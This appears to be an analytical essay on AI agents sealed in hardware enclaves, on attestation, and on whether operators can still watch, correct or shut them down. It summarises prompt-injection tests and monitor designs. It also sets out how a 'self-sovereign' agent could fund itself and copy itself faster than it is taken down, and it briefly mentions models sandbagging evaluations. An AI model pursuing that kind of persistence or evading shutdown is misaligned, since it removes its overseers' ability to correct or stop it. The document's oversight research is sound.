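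One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees, a developer at an organisation that researches blockchain risks, accepted responsibility for the team's agent. Someone else had launched a cryptocurrency linked to the agent, the developer said, "but we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does". This reading of the law is the developer's, not a court's, and it bases responsibility on the power to keep an agent running, which a team can still have after giving up access to the agent's memory, code and money.

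## The case that enclaves can strengthen oversight

Other researchers accept that an agent sealed in an enclave can be dangerous, but they blame the software inside rather than the enclave itself. The hardware protects whatever program the developer loads. If that program also contains a monitor, a rule against certain payments and a log of the agent's actions, the enclave protects those too, so neither the agent nor the host can alter them. The host can still stop the whole machine.

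An operator who runs an agent on their own server can install a monitor without an enclave. Enclaves matter more to those who must rely on a monitor running on someone else's machine, such as a company that rents its servers, a customer or a regulator. On an ordinary server, the host could disable the filter or edit the log and deny it. Attestation lets an outsider check that the filter was part of the program. The case for enclaves is therefore stronger for oversight by outsiders than for control by the operator.

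The monitor can be an AI model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system in which one model in an enclave supervises another. Its designers chose a supervising model from a different company than the three models it monitored, so that a shared origin would not bias its judgement.

### Omega: rules and logs beyond the agent's reach

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complete system called Omega. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company uses two agents to check sensitive financial records, one to analyse them and one to fetch documents. The agents run on a rented machine, use another company's model and call an outside fraud-scoring service.

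The company has three requirements. The cloud provider must not be able to read or alter the work, including the part that runs on graphics processors. The company must be able to verify the model, add-ons, tools and other agents involved, because the agent's decisions depend on these as well as on its own code. Every external action must comply with a rule and leave a record that an auditor can check.

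Omega puts many agents into one confidential virtual machine and uses a feature of AMD's chips to divide the machine into privilege levels. A small program at the top level measures the other software as it loads. Below it, an orchestrator launches the agents, checks their requests and keeps the log. The agents and the model run at the lowest level, where they cannot read or change anything above them. They have no network connection of their own, so every message to a tool or another agent must go through the orchestrator.

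The orchestrator compares each message with a policy before passing it on. A policy can list the permitted servers, files and email addresses, limit how often an agent uses a tool, or require the user's confirmation. In one test, a shopping agent read a planted instruction that guitars must be bought in pairs. The policy allowed one purchase, so the orchestrator would block a second even if the agent followed the instruction.

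The log records model queries, tool calls and policy decisions. Each stored entry has a number from a counter that only goes up, which reveals any attempt by the host to substitute an older copy. Users receive the relevant part of the log with their results, and Bodea and colleagues expect regulators to check logs on demand.

Several parties share the supervision. The agent's supplier writes a policy template, the user fills in the details and submits them with the task, and auditors read the log afterwards. The operator might be the supplier or the user, and the cloud host sees nothing. Apart from giving confirmations, the people in charge supervise by writing rules in advance, so they need to anticipate what could go wrong.

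Agents running on Omega took 7% longer per step than agents in ordinary virtual machines, and 36% longer than agents in containers, a lighter form of isolation. Omega was 5% to 20% faster than running each agent in its own confidential virtual machine. A policy check took about 40 milliseconds, while a query to the model took 1.67 seconds.

Bodea and colleagues tested security by planting five kinds of malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts without the policies and in none with them. One kind of attack changed the amount of a money transfer, and stopping it depends on the user noticing the change and refusing to confirm it.

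Bodea and colleagues designed the attacks and wrote a policy to fit each one, which makes these results less impressive. The tests show that the orchestrator enforces a suitable rule, but an operator might not have thought of that rule. Blocking an attack also doesn't fully restore a misled agent. The largest model they tested made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts normally, 71% after they planted the instructions, and 81% once the policies were also in force. For the smallest model, the figures were 76%, 18% and 27%.

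The prototype also lacked the privilege levels and the measured start-up. Bodea and colleagues estimated from a separate measurement that the privilege levels would add almost no delay, but the security tests ran without these levels, which are supposed to keep a hijacked agent away from the orchestrator. The tests therefore support the policy checks, which an operator could also run without an enclave, but did not test the hardware's contribution.

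### AgenTEE: isolation without supervision

Isolation by itself doesn't give anyone oversight. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for phones and other personal devices that puts an agent's code, its model and any third-party apps into separate confidential virtual machines. Each supplier checks the attestation of its own virtual machine before sending it secret code or model weights. The machines exchange data through shared memory that the device's operating system cannot read.

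The system relies on Arm's CCA, which no commercial hardware supported yet, so Abdollahi and colleagues used a prototype on a small, inexpensive computer board. They ran a chatbot and a trip planner with two small models. Queries took at most 5.15% longer than when the same parts ran as ordinary programs. The board was so slow that a chatbot query to the larger model took more than four and a half minutes with or without enclaves, but the result suggests that an agent can be divided among several enclaves without slowing it much.

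Nobody in AgenTEE's design supervises what the agent does. The suppliers verify that their own components are intact, and the user's device relays requests and answers but cannot inspect the agent. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge the danger of prompt injection, but AgenTEE has no policy check or action log to limit the consequences. If the user is also the operator, AgenTEE removes their ability to inspect the agent without giving them a new means of control.

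### VET: proof of an agent's actions without a seal

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, start from the same worry as the builders of tee_hee_he, that a host can swap an agent's model, alter its replies or impersonate it. Instead of sealing the agent, their framework, VET, requires proof that each output came from the agent. The agent has a public identity document (AID) that lists its parts and how to verify each one:

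AID = ((Core, V_Core), {(t, V_t) for every tool t})

Core describes the agent's model, and V_Core is the method for checking the model's replies. Each tool t also has a checking method, V_t. A hash of the document identifies the agent, so replacing the model or a tool changes the identifier. A verifier accepts an output only if every step behind it has a valid proof and the steps fit together. Grigor and colleagues prove that forging an output requires breaking the proof method for at least one part.

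One proof method, the Web Proof, doesn't need an enclave. When the agent queries a model over an encrypted web connection, an independent notary takes part in the encryption, so the host can't complete the session alone. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange without seeing its contents. The host can later reveal selected parts, and anyone can check that they came from the model company's server. The attestation for tee_hee_he could not show which model had written a reply. A Web Proof would have shown this, but the verifier would still have to trust the notary and the model company.

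The other method Grigor and colleagues tested sends the request through an enclave that relays it and certifies the exchange. This added at most about 20% to the response time, but the relay handles the text unencrypted, so the text's confidentiality depends on the hardware. Web Proofs added roughly 15% to 80% to the response time for the first message of a conversation. By the thirty-second message, responses took between two and eight times as long as without proofs, because the agent resends the whole conversation each time. They also built a trading agent that used the relay for public market data and Web Proofs for the model. It took about six seconds per decision, which is fast enough for occasional trades.

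With VET, anyone who has the identity document can do the checking, but only after the event. The host can still withhold or delay an output, show only the results it likes, or present an old proof as new. Grigor and colleagues want to close these gaps because their eventual aim is an agent that its host cannot influence.

Some of these gaps are useful to an operator who hosts the agent. The operator can hold back a dangerous message or switch the agent off, but can't pass off their own words as the agent's. VET thus gives followers much of the assurance that tee_hee_he's builders wanted, while the operator keeps the power to intervene. It protects depositors less, because a host with a copy of the wallet key could still take the money, although the transfer would lack a valid proof.

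### How much attestation adds to ordinary checks

Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, tried to measure what each layer of protection contributes. In their design, the agent can only propose an action x, and a separate program decides whether to carry it out:

Execute(x) ⟺ A(x) ∧ P(x) ∧ V(x) ∧ (R(x) ≤ τ)

All four conditions must hold. A(x) means the request has a valid credential, P(x) means it obeys the rules on who may use which tools and data, and V(x) means the program about to perform the action has a valid attestation. R(x) is a risk score from 0 to 100, and τ is the highest score the operator will accept.

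They generated 2,000 artificial requests, of which 1,093 were attacks, and added the checks in stages. They then repeated the exercise on nine more sets of requests.

| Checks in force | Attacks blocked (average of ten sets) |
|---|---|
| Permissions based on the requester's role | 70.5% |
| The same, plus a ban on reaching another customer's data | 74.3% |
| The same, plus further policy rules and a risk limit | 76.7% |
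| The same, plus a credential check, an attestation check or both | 77.5% |

Attestation added only 0.8 percentage points, and the credential check blocked the same attacks. This was partly an artefact of the data, in which every bad credential came with a tampered program. When Ali and colleagues separated the two faults, 92 attacks across the ten sets got past the policy rules. The credential check caught 61 of them, the attestation check caught 58, and together they caught all 92.

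The experiment didn't measure what isolation adds, because the isolation layer was a stand-in that ran in the same process as everything else, with no barrier around it. The attestation also came from software instead of a chip. Ali and colleagues warn against treating the small gain as the overall value of these protections. Omega's security tests also ran without its internal barriers, so neither project shows how well an enclave would contain a hijacked agent.

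Many attacks got past every layer. In the first set of requests, 47% of prompt injections and 58% of attempts to exploit planted memories succeeded, because they were requests for tools and data that the requester was allowed to use. The percentages depend on how Ali and colleagues generated the requests, but the same weakness appeared when they replayed attacks from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark. Their policy checks blocked 523 of 588 harmful goals and left 91 of 97 legitimate tasks unaffected. One attack they missed was a phishing link sent to a genuine colleague, because the recipient was permitted and the rules did not cover the message's content. Omega probably wouldn't keep its perfect score against attacks of this kind either, unless someone had written a rule about the content.

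### Safety tests inside enclaves

Enclaves can also help outsiders test a model before they rely on it. A company may refuse to hand over its model's weights, and the testers may want to hide their questions so that the company can't train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which both sides encrypt this material and send it to an enclave. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

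When someone later uses the model in another enclave, each reply comes with a statement linking it to that score, so the user can check that the company hasn't substituted a different model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court to prove that an audited model was driving at the time of an accident.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which could not use graphics processors, and tested a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on three benchmarks. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, against 202 on a graphics processor. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a comparable ordinary processor and $0.12 on the graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a graphics processor matches the price for the ordinary processor. At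 these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. They expect enclaves with graphics processors to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold.

The protocol also lets a company submit a compressed model for testing and deploy the full one, using the compressed model's score as an approximation of the full model's. The user then has firm proof of a score, but for a model slightly different from the one deployed.

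In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) went further by testing a company's secret model. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with an Nvidia H100 graphics processor and gave it unpublished questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, a non-profit AI auditing organisation, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. A similar pilot in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, had used only the much older GPT-2 and five rows of test data.

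In this scheme, whoever launches the enclave gets one extra power, the ability to turn it off, so the arrangement can protect both sides' secrets without making the program unstoppable. AVERI still had to trust Google in some respects. Google did not rebuild its software from open components, so AVERI could not inspect all of it, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An evaluator that suspected Google of deliberate cheating would have reason to want stronger assurances.

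Trask and colleagues also speculate that if a model tampered with its weights or test environment, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the program would halt. The basic measurement stops at launch, so this would work only if the measured software kept checking for changes while it ran.

### Checking compliance with rules and agreements

Regulators could use the same methods to check how an organisation uses AI. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies attestation to public bodies that use AI to assess grant applications. It cites as a precedent a Microsoft service that publishes a list of the versions it has approved for the model, the supporting software and the model's standing instructions.

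In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whether rival states could check each other's compliance with limits on AI. They propose six layers of evidence, one of which is security features built into AI chips, including enclaves. The others are taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They think chips that record traces of their own activity could eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

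That remains a research agenda. States may not trust the suppliers of each other's chips, and they might have to replace insecure chips already in use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the taps, sensors and chip-based checks until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner. The proposals cover only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so they wouldn't detect a single agent on a rented machine.

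### Proving the code and proving the behaviour

Attestation identifies a program but does not show how it will behave, which is the main objection to relying on it for oversight. An outsider who knows exactly which model an enclave contains may still be unable to predict how it will handle an unfamiliar request, because nobody can read a model's weights the way they read ordinary code. Baker and colleagues raise a similar problem for regulation. An inspector might verify that a model scored below a set limit on a risk test, but someone still has to show that the limit addresses the danger.

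An attested safety test narrows this gap by providing evidence about behaviour, but only for the questions in the test. Schnabl and colleagues note that some models deliberately underperform during evaluations. The signature on such a model's score would be genuine, but the score would be misleading.

Supporters reply that an outsider who can't predict the model can still verify that a particular monitor was checking it. Jin and colleagues built their guardrail system on this principle. A public program containing the guardrail code starts first, and the enclave measures it. The developer then loads a private agent into that program, which checks the agent's inputs and outputs. Each reply can carry a signed statement that the user verifies in about five milliseconds, without seeing the developer's instructions to the agent. The system took 25% to 38% longer to run the guardrail and produce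 replies. It also needed a machine that cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one, though that was only 19 cents an hour.

Jin and colleagues nevertheless warn developers not to advertise this as proof of safety. Since the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can study it and look for harmful answers it lets through. They give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers while presenting a valid proof. The private agent might also exploit a flaw in the surrounding program to bypass the guardrail, so they recommend letting developers add only text instructions, not executable code.

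In their own tests, the AI model that judged whether content was safe ran outside the enclave, and the program called it through OpenRouter. The attestation covered the code that made the call, but users also had to trust the outside service to run the right model.

The supporters are right that an outsider can know a given monitor ran, if the hardware is intact and nobody can forge its attestations. The value of that knowledge depends on the monitor. Proof that Jin and colleagues' unreliable content filter ran would not make the filter more reliable. Attestation is more useful for a simple rule, such as a cap on payments, because a reader can tell from the code what the rule will block. A cap also works without anyone watching, whereas a monitor that only raises an alarm is useful only if someone can respond, for example by stopping the agent.

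## Whether the operator can still stop the agent

Whether anyone can stop a sealed agent depends partly on what stopping it means. Shutdown can mean switching off the agent's machine, keeping the program from starting again, cutting off the services it relies on, withdrawing its keys, or recovering its accounts and money. Different people can take each step, and an operator may need several of these steps to end a harm.

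### Five kinds of shutdown

Halting one machine is usually the easiest part of stopping an agent, because an enclave doesn't prevent the host, or a customer renting the machine, from switching it off. Halting stops new actions but doesn't reverse earlier payments, and an order the agent has already placed with an exchange can still go through.

Preventing a restart is harder than stopping the agent, because anyone with a copy of the program can run it on another machine. The old agent differs from a fresh copy in its memory and keys. If these existed only in the halted enclave, the old agent cannot be recovered. If they survive in encrypted storage, whoever runs the key-release service can withhold the decryption key, so that a restarted copy cannot access the old accounts. An operator can rule out a restart with the old memory and keys only by controlling that service or the only stored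 copy.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, describes agents that outlive their owners. Such an agent freezes when its wallet can't pay for its next transaction and revives when anyone tops up the wallet, even decades later. This is plausible for code and records stored on a blockchain that is still running. An agent in an enclave could be revived only if someone also supplied a machine and the agent's keys had survived.

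Some of the builders Hu and colleagues interviewed pointed out that companies supplying outside services, such as the model, can stop an agent. Anthropic once suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and later restored it. An agent that depended on either model would have been idle in the meantime, with or without an enclave. The operator can close an account held in the operator's own name, but otherwise can only ask the supplier to cut off the agent. A model supplier can't stop an agent this way if the agent runs an open model inside its enclave.

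Whether someone can withdraw a key depends on who issued it. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Blocking credentials works for passwords and access keys that a service can stop accepting, but not for a wallet key that the program generated inside an enclave, because a blockchain normally accepts any valid signature made with that key. Removing the program from the key-release list doesn't help immediately either, since the running program already has its secrets.

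An operator can avoid this problem by limiting the agent's authority before launch. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes permission rules for blockchain accounts that depend on current conditions, so a payment allowed today might be refused tomorrow. Such rules can include spending limits and temporary keys. An agent with a temporary key loses its authority when the key expires, even if nobody can reach the agent.

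Recovering money depends on the kind of account. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security for agents that handle money, uses "digital wallet" for three arrangements: a wallet on a blockchain, an account in which a company holds the customer's money, and a payment credential that someone delegates to an agent. A company that holds the money can freeze or return it. With a delegated credential, the money stays in the owner's account, so the owner only has to cancel the credential. If a blockchain wallet's only key is inside an enclave, nobody can move the money without the program running there.

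Outsiders can still make that money hard to spend. Hu and Fangting expect control to shift to the businesses around a blockchain, including companies that issue stablecoins (tokens meant to keep the value of an ordinary currency) and can freeze them. A freeze stops the agent from spending the tokens but doesn't return them to the operator. Overriding the blockchain itself is much harder. In 2016, Ethereum's users had to adopt a disputed change to the whole network to halt a single program, The DAO.

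### A faulty payments agent

Suppose a firm uses an agent to pay suppliers from a blockchain wallet containing $200,000. The agent starts treating payment reminders as new invoices and overpays by about $5,000 an hour. The firm's options depend on the enclave's code and on who runs the machine.

In one arrangement, the code accepts signed orders from the firm to stop the agent or install a new version. The firm stops the agent, and its engineers install a version that recognises reminders. The repaired agent takes over the old wallet, and the firm asks the suppliers to refund the overpayments. If the faulty program doesn't respond, the firm can have the machine switched off. However, anyone who steals the firm's key can also stop or replace the agent.

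Now suppose the enclave is fully sealed and runs on one machine in the firm's office. The firm can cut the power, but if the wallet key exists only in the enclave's memory, doing so immediately would lose the $200,000 left in the wallet. The agent would take forty hours to overpay suppliers by that much, and honest suppliers would probably return most of it. The firm might therefore be better off leaving a faulty agent running, even though it can shut the agent down at any time.

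The firm would avoid this loss if the wallet key survived in encrypted storage, because it could then switch the agent off and restart it later. But if the key could be released only to the original, faulty program, no other version could use the money. The firm could pause the overpayments but couldn't repair the agent or pay anyone else from the wallet.

In a third arrangement, the sealed agent runs on machines that belong to several other companies and pays them from its own wallet. Each company can switch off its own machine, but the firm has no hosting account to close. It would have to persuade every host to shut the agent down, or persuade an essential supplier to stop serving it, and the overpayments would continue in the meantime. Axios similarly says that powerful AI systems in general run across many computers, so there is no single machine to unplug.

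The table compares the firm's five powers, assuming that payments are public and the only wallet key is in the enclave's memory.

| Power | Firm has an update and stop key | Sealed, on the firm's own machine | Sealed, on other companies' machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch its actions | Payments, and anything the code reports | Payments, and anything the code reports | Payments, and anything the code reports |
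| Inspect its internal state | Only if an update reveals it | No | No |
| Change its code | Yes | No | No |
| Stop it | Yes | Yes, but the firm loses the wallet | Only if the hosts or an essential supplier cooperate |
| Take back its accounts and money | Yes, through an update | No | No |

The hardware could be identical in all three cases. The firm can't repair the agent or recover the money once the agent is sealed, and moving the agent to other companies' machines means the firm can't stop it without their help.

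The choice of account also matters. If the agent paid suppliers through a credential for the firm's ordinary bank account, then under any of the three arrangements the firm could ask the bank to cancel that credential. Cancelling it would stop the overpayments and protect the rest of the $200,000, even if the firm couldn't reach the program.

### Intelligence autonomy and execution autonomy

Confusion about stopping agents comes partly from two meanings of "autonomous". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the overlap between AI and cryptocurrency, distinguishes intelligence autonomy from execution autonomy. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on perception, learning and experience instead of strictly following preset rules. Execution autonomy is a program's ability to keep running as written when people try to tamper with it, censor it or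 shut it down.

A smart contract, which is a program that a blockchain runs, can have a lot of execution autonomy and no intelligence autonomy. It may only release a payment on a certain date, but thousands of computers run it and no single owner can switch it off. Most AI agents have a lot of intelligence autonomy but little execution autonomy. The payments agent decides which messages are invoices, but whoever runs its server can shut it down.

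Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet automates an agent's payments, letting it pay without waiting for a person's approval, but doesn't make the agent more intelligent or harder to shut down. They are responding to some sellers of "agentic wallets", who claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn and spend. Agents can also get automated payments from ordinary financial companies, and the people who run an agent's model or servers can still switch it off.

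An enclave protects a program from tampering but doesn't keep it running, so it provides only part of what an agent needs for execution autonomy. Allen and colleagues treat availability, the assurance that a program keeps running, as a strength of blockchains rather than enclaves.

The distinction also explains why people disagree about how independent a sealed agent is. Grigor and colleagues call an agent's autonomy nominal if its host can override it, impersonate it or manipulate its outputs. An agent that runs entirely inside a working enclave could have more than nominal autonomy by this definition, because the host can't change what it does. It would still lack execution autonomy in Allen and colleagues' sense, because the host can stop it from doing anything.

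Allen and colleagues argue from how servers work and didn't test any agents. Their argument is convincing for an agent that runs on one machine or depends on one essential supplier. Notably, the team behind the survey includes people from Ritual and from Teleport and Flashbots, the groups that helped build tee_hee_he. They still name unstoppable agents as a danger that could come from combining AI with decentralised systems.

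A developer might try to combine an enclave's secrecy with a blockchain's availability. Allen and colleagues consider current blockchains poorly suited to the storage and computing that AI development requires. A blockchain can keep an agent's wallet and records available, but the model will usually run on somebody's servers. An agent that no one person could stop would need to be able to survive the loss of any of those servers.

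### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues describe how an agent might reach that point. Their "self-sovereign agent" works unsupervised, covers its own expenses, can move or copy itself between machines, and can adapt when conditions change. They divide the path to self-sovereignty into four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computing that a person supplies | Someone stops the program or revokes its credentials |
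| 2. Economically self-sustained | Earn enough to cover its own costs | Someone shuts down its machine, regardless of how much money it has |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies of itself on other machines | People remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its own methods and code to keep going | No single organisation can end it alone |

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected income over some period, E[R], at least covers its operating costs over the same period:

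E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs are for running the model (inf), using outside tools (tool), renting computers and storage (cloud), paying transaction fees (tx), and repeating failed work (retry). Even a highly profitable agent at this level depends on its machine, which Qu and colleagues call its choke point.

At Level 3, stopping one copy no longer stops the agent. Qu and colleagues say this kind of persistence becomes practical when

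λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new copies start working and λ_takedown is the rate at which others shut copies down. An operator who can switch off one machine may therefore have no real power to end the agent, even if that machine has no enclave.

The agent persists through money and copying, and none of the four levels requires an enclave. By these definitions, tee_hee_he was only at Level 1, even though it ran in an enclave, because people supplied its machine and its access to a model. A program outside an enclave that could pay its bills and copy itself would be much harder to stop.

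A strict seal could even hinder copying. A Level 3 agent has to pass its keys and memory to its copies. If the enclave's code never exports the keys, a copy can get them only through a key-release service, and whoever controls the approved list could refuse. That person could then contain the agent in a way that isn't possible with an ordinary program whose keys anyone can copy.

Developers may also have a financial reason to keep some control. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide money between an agent's copies and its developer. Each copy might keep everything it earns, all copies might share a wallet with the developer, or each might keep a private wallet and pass its surplus to the developer. With a shared wallet, the developer profits from all the copies and can limit them by withdrawing the money. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear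 first.

The paper argues that the main techniques for a Level 4 agent already exist separately, but it doesn't claim that such an agent exists. It acknowledges that agents' errors accumulate over long tasks and that attempts at self-improvement can damage existing abilities. Adding copies would not solve either problem, since each copy could fail in the same way.

If such agents do appear, Qu and colleagues want authorities to be able to freeze or seize an agent's funds and to hold liable anyone who materially helped deploy it or profited from it. They also suggest watching for unusual automated purchases of computing. Another possible remedy is a chip that runs only with a valid licence, an idea Axios attributes to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Refusing the licence would stop an agent on that chip no matter who owned the machine, but the think tank says existing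 versions need to be made harder to bypass.

Qu and colleagues argue that centralised control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't rule them out, since an agent could spread across providers and countries. This is reasonable as a claim about whether any such agent will exist, but it applies less to a particular firm's agent, which may depend on one host, one model supplier or one bank. That agent would first need money to replace each of these.

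### Earning a living

Qu and colleagues' main evidence that agents can't yet support themselves is a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. That figure is now badly out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 in mid-2026. By November, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also reports 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

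These figures are the share of projects in which human judges considered the agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. They don't measure profit, because nobody in the test pays the agent. The "dollars earned" that Scale Labs lists are what the successful projects cost when people did them. The agent also gets each project with a brief and the necessary files, so it doesn't have to find a client, agree on a price or collect payment.

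Scale AI, which helped create the index, reports that the median project is worth about $200 and takes a person 11.5 hours. If every project paid $200, and clients paid only for acceptable work, an agent with a 41.3% success rate would earn roughly $83 per attempt. It would lose money if its average cost per attempt, including a share of its other expenses, exceeded that amount.

In its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project and other models up to $50. Even at the newer success rate, an agent that spent $150 on every project would lose $67 per attempt. Actual spending was probably lower, since the Center chose limits that most projects wouldn't reach. The agent might also do better by accepting only the kinds of work it does well. Qu and colleagues complained that no comprehensive benchmark measured both income and costs, and the Remote Labor Index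 still doesn't measure both.

In early December 2026, the research company Andon Labs published a test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model started five businesses without human help, with $1,000 for each business. All fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but made no sales. One business, which sold same-day funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

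The losses show that these models couldn't quickly turn strong technical skills into income. The models might still be able to run a profitable company, since 77 hours is a short time for any new business and the rules prohibited unsolicited sales messages. Even a profitable business would have depended on a bank's willingness to serve it, because the businesses used ordinary US bank accounts and debit cards.

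In an earlier experiment, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an older OpenAI model took over an existing phone app for 24 hours. The app went from 61 to 66 users but earned no new revenue, and the experiment lost $447. The agent improved the app's code but spent much of the day looking for a way to reach customers, a problem that doesn't arise in the freelance test.

Two pieces from the research group Epoch AI also advise against reading too much into task scores. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the Remote Labor Index and similar tests use well-defined, mostly self-contained tasks, so a high score wouldn't show that AI can do a whole job. Hong (2026) tried six models on the group's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

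Qu and colleagues reply that an agent doesn't have to be good at every kind of work, because it could specialise in one or run only when it had profitable work to do. It might not need to sell its labour at all. The original Spore.fun agent funded itself with its own cryptocurrency token, although Qu and colleagues consider token sales a fragile source of income. Even though the agent had plenty of money, its developers reportedly had a kill switch.

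## Whether the operator can still see what the agent does

An off switch is useful only if someone notices that the agent has gone wrong. An enclave hides the agent's memory, reasoning, keys and prompts (the texts it sends to the model). It can't hide what the agent does in the outside world, and it only partly hides how the agent uses the machine. Unless the agent's code reports more, the operator has to rely on this evidence.

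### What outsiders can observe

Meta runs some of WhatsApp's AI features in confidential virtual machines, a service it calls Private Processing. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) explains what its staff can observe from outside the virtual machines. On each host, Meta records newly started programs, hardware changes, network connections and lookups of internet addresses. The virtual machines report their total processor, memory and disk use, and the graphics processors report figures such as temperature and power draw. Meta leaves out figures for individual programs and limits the time resolution of the totals, because a very detailed record could reveal something about users' data.

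Encrypted messages can also reveal their length and timing. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review for the security company NCC Group, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) found that Google's equivalent service didn't pad messages to a standard size, so an observer could work out the length of each request and reply. If the service summarises every email on arrival, the observer also learns when emails arrive. An operator could tell from this kind of information when an agent is busy and roughly how much it writes, but not what it writes.

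| Evidence outside the enclave | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payments on a public blockchain | Overspending, or payments to unknown recipients | A normal-looking payment that a fraudster talked the agent into |
| Public posts | Abuse, obvious falsehoods, leaked secrets | Anything the agent says in private |
| Network connections | Contact with an unexpected server, or a flood of requests | A harmful message sent through a permitted service |
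| Processor, memory and power use | Crashes and endless loops | An agent working smoothly towards the wrong goal |
| Length and timing of encrypted messages | Unusual bursts of activity, or silence | Almost any fault in the content |

The firm whose payments agent mistook reminders for new invoices would discover the overpayments by comparing payments with its own records. From outside the enclave, it couldn't tell whether the model had misread the reminders or a stranger had planted an instruction, and those faults need different repairs. It would also get no warning before the first wrong payment went out. A false memory can stay hidden for longer. One Spore.fun agent believed it owned "Betty's token", and nobody outside the enclave could have known until the agent posted about the token or acted on the belief.

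### Three services that shut out their providers

Apple, Meta and Google provide the best evidence on how a company runs AI without reading what goes into it. Each lets a phone send requests to a large model in a data centre. Each is the operator responsible for its service, yet tries to prevent its own staff from reading those requests. The user can still read both the request and the reply.

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024. The model has to read the user's request, so end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, wouldn't work. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets five requirements instead. The servers must delete a user's data after replying, technical barriers must enforce Apple's promises, and staff must have no privileged access while the system runs. An attacker must be unable to target one user without attempting a broad break-in,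 and outside researchers must be able to check Apple's claims.

Apple's staff can't read users' data even while they are fixing an outage. Apple left remote login, debugging tools and general-purpose logging out of the servers, so only logs and measurements that it has specified in advance and audited can leave them. Equipment outside the sealed servers receives enough information about each request to send it to the right model, but nothing that identifies the user.

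Meta also disabled remote login, but it describes several ways for technical information to leave its virtual machines. A program can export a line of text only if the line matches a pattern on an approved list. The software redacts error reports before they leave. Numerical counters leave without further filtering, since Meta considers them free of user data. Engineers can also request certain diagnostics, subject to rate limits. The text filters are part of the measured image, so Meta has to release a new version to change them.

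Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute* lists timely suggestions and summaries of recordings on Pixel phones as examples of the service's uses. Google turned off core dumps, the copies of a program's memory that engineers normally study after a crash. Anderson and colleagues watched over a shared screen as Google crashed three of the service's programs, and no dump appeared. Engineers could still see error messages. Google told the reviewers that its software reduces these to fixed wording wherever it handles user data, but acknowledged that this step could have bugs.

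The reviewers concluded that users have strong protection against a rogue employee, but not against Google as a whole, which could authorise modified software that copied their data. They considered this unavoidable because whoever designs the chips can include a way to extract the data, and running an AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than techniques for computing on hidden data can now handle.

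These companies gave up the ability to inspect users' conversations but can still change the software. In 2026 Apple extended its service to Google's data centres, and its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple keeps complete control of the software there. Meta can revoke a version of its software, and says it would consider disabling the service if it couldn't fix a flaw that weakened the service's guarantees. Either company can replace a faulty model for everyone, but it has to find out about the fault without reading anyone's conversations.

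An employer that gives its staff Apple devices may be unable to control the software, as Apple can, or see the conversation, as the user can. SimpleMDM, which sells software for managing such devices, complained in 2025 that employers couldn't track or report on the use of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, or feed records of it into their security systems.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

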